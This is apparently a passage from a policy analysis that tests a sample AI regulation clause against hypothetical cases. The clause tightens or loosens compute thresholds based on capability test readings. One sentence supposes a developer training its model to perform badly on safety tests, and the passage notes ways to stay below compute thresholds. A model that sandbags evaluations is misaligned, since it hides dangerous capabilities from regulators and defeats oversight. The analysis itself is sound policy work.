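
On 3 April the Institute measures 55 hours. At a doubling every four months, that increase would have taken almost nine months. Alder has to postpone publication. On 14 April the second team measures 48 hours, and the threshold falls to 4 × 10^24 FLOP the same day. Two competitors with models in the new range have until 13 June to complete the safety test. The tightening lapses on 11 October unless the Board renews it.

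The clause works here because only 11 days pass between the first reading and the new threshold. The European procedure, which takes nine months by the earlier calculation, would have ended in January 2029, long after Alder's model was on thousands of computers.

A developer can still defeat the clause by ignoring the law or publishing from abroad. More efficient training can also defeat it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model like Alder's will need less than 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months, and its developer won't have to show it to the Institute. Besides fine-tuning and using more compute when the model runs, *Beyond Training* lists two other ways to stay below a compute threshold, which the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a model. A test of the finished model can detect the results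 of all four, but only if the Institute sees the model and gives it as much computing power as a determined attacker would. A model that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would pass unnoticed.

### A government that is also a customer

Cedar is a domestic developer that sells to the defence ministry. Its best model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and its foreign rivals' models took more than 8 × 10^26. On 1 June 2028 the government asks the Board to raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 for everyone, which would exempt Cedar and none of its rivals.

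On 4 June the Institute publishes its latest reading of 70 hours for Cedar's model. The Board cannot hold a vote, because the clause requires a year of readings below 20 hours. A model with the capability is very unlikely to get such a year by luck. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the capability and the errors are independent, the chance that twelve in a row miss it is about 4 in a billion. But if Cedar trained the model to do badly on tests, all twelve could be wrong for the same reason.

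Now suppose Cedar's model really has tested at about 15 hours for a year. The Board publishes a proposal on 15 June, takes comments until 13 September and votes on 20 September. One of the government's two members is the deputy defence minister, who can't vote, so the other four, including both opposition members, must all agree. If they do, raising the threshold is probably right even though the government benefits.

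A government that loses this vote can still persuade its majority in parliament to repeal the clause, or it can withhold the Institute's funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the congressional bill, points out that the bill gives its new Under Secretary no authorized budget, no hiring authority and very little power to charge fees. Under the sample clause, an Institute without staff would produce no readings. That would block every tightening as well as every loosening, so Alder would publish its model on 10 April. A levy on developers, paid directly to the Institute, would make the Institute harder to defund.

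### A worn-out test

On 8 January 2029 the Institute tests a model from a third developer, Elm, which completes 93 percent of the tasks. The longest task takes an expert 60 hours, so the Institute's reading of 150 hours is an extrapolation. On 19 January the second team, using newer tasks on well-defended networks, measures 15 hours. The two readings differ by a factor of ten, and both teams can defend their methods.

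A third team measures 60 hours on 12 February. That is the middle reading, so the tightening begins that day and lasts until 11 August. The Institute has until 8 April to adopt a harder test. If it fails to do so, the panel has until 8 May.

Taking the middle of the three readings meant nobody had to decide which of the first two teams was right. It also limits what a single dishonest evaluator can do, because one absurd reading cannot push the result outside the range of the other two.

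But the third team could just as easily have measured 20 hours, and then nothing would have happened. If new teams are equally likely to agree with either side, the outcome is a coin toss. Replacing the test also creates a chance for abuse, because someone has to decide what result on the new test is equivalent to 40 hours on the old one. Setting that equivalent twice as high would give developers another four months of growth before the clause applied.

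### Removing one part at a time

Without the expiry date, the emergency measure in the first case would probably become permanent without a vote. The threshold would stay at 4 × 10^24 FLOP after October, and the Board could raise it again only after a year of readings below 20 hours. Released models rarely become less capable, so Alder's model would be unlikely to meet that condition.

Replacing the Board with a single minister does little harm in the second case, because Cedar's reading of 70 hours blocks the minister just as it blocked the Board. The separate fact-finder matters more here than the number of votes, since the number of votes protects the public only when the readings allow a choice. But the minister could end Alder's tightening in April with one signature, so the clause fails in the first case too.

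If lawmakers made the rules as easy to loosen as to tighten, the clause would fail in one of the cases, and which one would depend on how they did it. Alder's model would escape action until the summer of 2029 if tightening had to wait, as loosening does, for a year of readings and a comment period. If they instead made loosening as quick as tightening, two low readings would exempt Cedar. A test that misses the capability 20 percent of the time gives two wrong low readings in 4 percent of pairs. With one independent pair a month, a dangerous model has a 39 percent chance of gaining an exemption within a year, even if nobody cheats.

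### The case against easier tightening

The clause is based on the assumption that officials mostly face pressure to loosen the rules. But regulators can also gain from wider powers, through larger budgets, more staff and more influence over important companies. An official might therefore prefer a threshold ten times too low, the opposite bias to the one in the earlier worked example. If the right change were from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, this official would choose 3 × 10^24. Making the threshold easy to lower would then make it easier for this official to set it too low.

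Needless restriction also does harm. It could stop a hospital from using Alder's model to find the holes in its own network before criminals do. The Center for Data Innovation warns that too broad a definition subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Mehta warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench the largest laboratories, because only they can afford them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for obligations proportionate to risk for similar reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further by proposing a compute threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

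False alarms would also be more common than the earlier figures suggest, because the Institute tests many models. If ten models a month were just below the trip level, and each reading had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrongly high, the chance of at least one false tightening in a year would be 26 percent.

The clause partly addresses this concern. An official who wants more power cannot start a tightening, because only the readings can trigger one. A tightening imposes a duty to test, and models already in use stay available for 60 days. Three members can end a mistaken tightening, a court must rule on a challenge within three weeks, and the Board cannot make the change permanent.

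It leaves other parts unanswered. The Institute, too, gains importance from alarms, and it writes the annex. The hospital cannot sue, and nobody compensates Alder for a false alarm. The most serious gap is that readings for a second model can start a new 180 days as soon as the first period ends. A type of model that tests at 5 hours today would reach 40 within a year at the assumed rate, so tightenings might follow one another without a break, even if better defences had made a 40-hour model harmless. Lawmakers could cap the total days, but the days might run out during a real emergency. They would do better to require the legislature to vote on the trip level every year or two.

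### Comparable clauses in published drafts

No published bill or model law appears to contain a full clause of this kind. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, whose July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has many of the same parts but doesn't connect them. Its emergency orders apply only to models above the compute threshold, and no official can lower that threshold, so neither an emergency order nor a threshold change could cover Alder's model. In Cedar's case, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold without another body's vote.

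The bill's emergency procedure also has weaker checks than the summary of it suggests. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A final order requires a prior technical assessment only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, and a provisional order never requires one. Until a final order follows, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and only final orders must be published. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts. It also extends an order to models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, and the sample clause should do the same.

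*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, comes closer to an automatic tightening. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and let the head of a technical body change that figure immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The draft doesn't limit this power to tightening or require a test to be met first. The same body could grant exemptions for activities its head considered safe, and these would stand unless a Council member vetoed them. If the Council did nothing, an emergency tightening would end but an exemption would continue, which is the opposite of what the sample clause is meant to do.

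The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) combines emergency powers with permits based on private audits. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the group's director, Green-Lowe, told a critic of the 2024 version that its emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. This sets a time limit, but the president alone could remove it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would let a cabinet secretary set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation after consulting experts, so the secretary would choose both what is measured and the level. According to the Cato Institute, a broader federal draft from June 2026 had sunset clauses for most of its major provisions. Ending a whole programme on a fixed date, however, does not limit each use of a power while the programme lasts.

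The legal think tank LawAI offers one explanation for these gaps, having warned that updating mechanisms would probably drop out of California's AI legislation unless they had "key champions". Developers have an obvious reason to champion a power to raise thresholds, but fewer groups have a clear reason to support a two-way clause with a funded fact-finder and a deadline.
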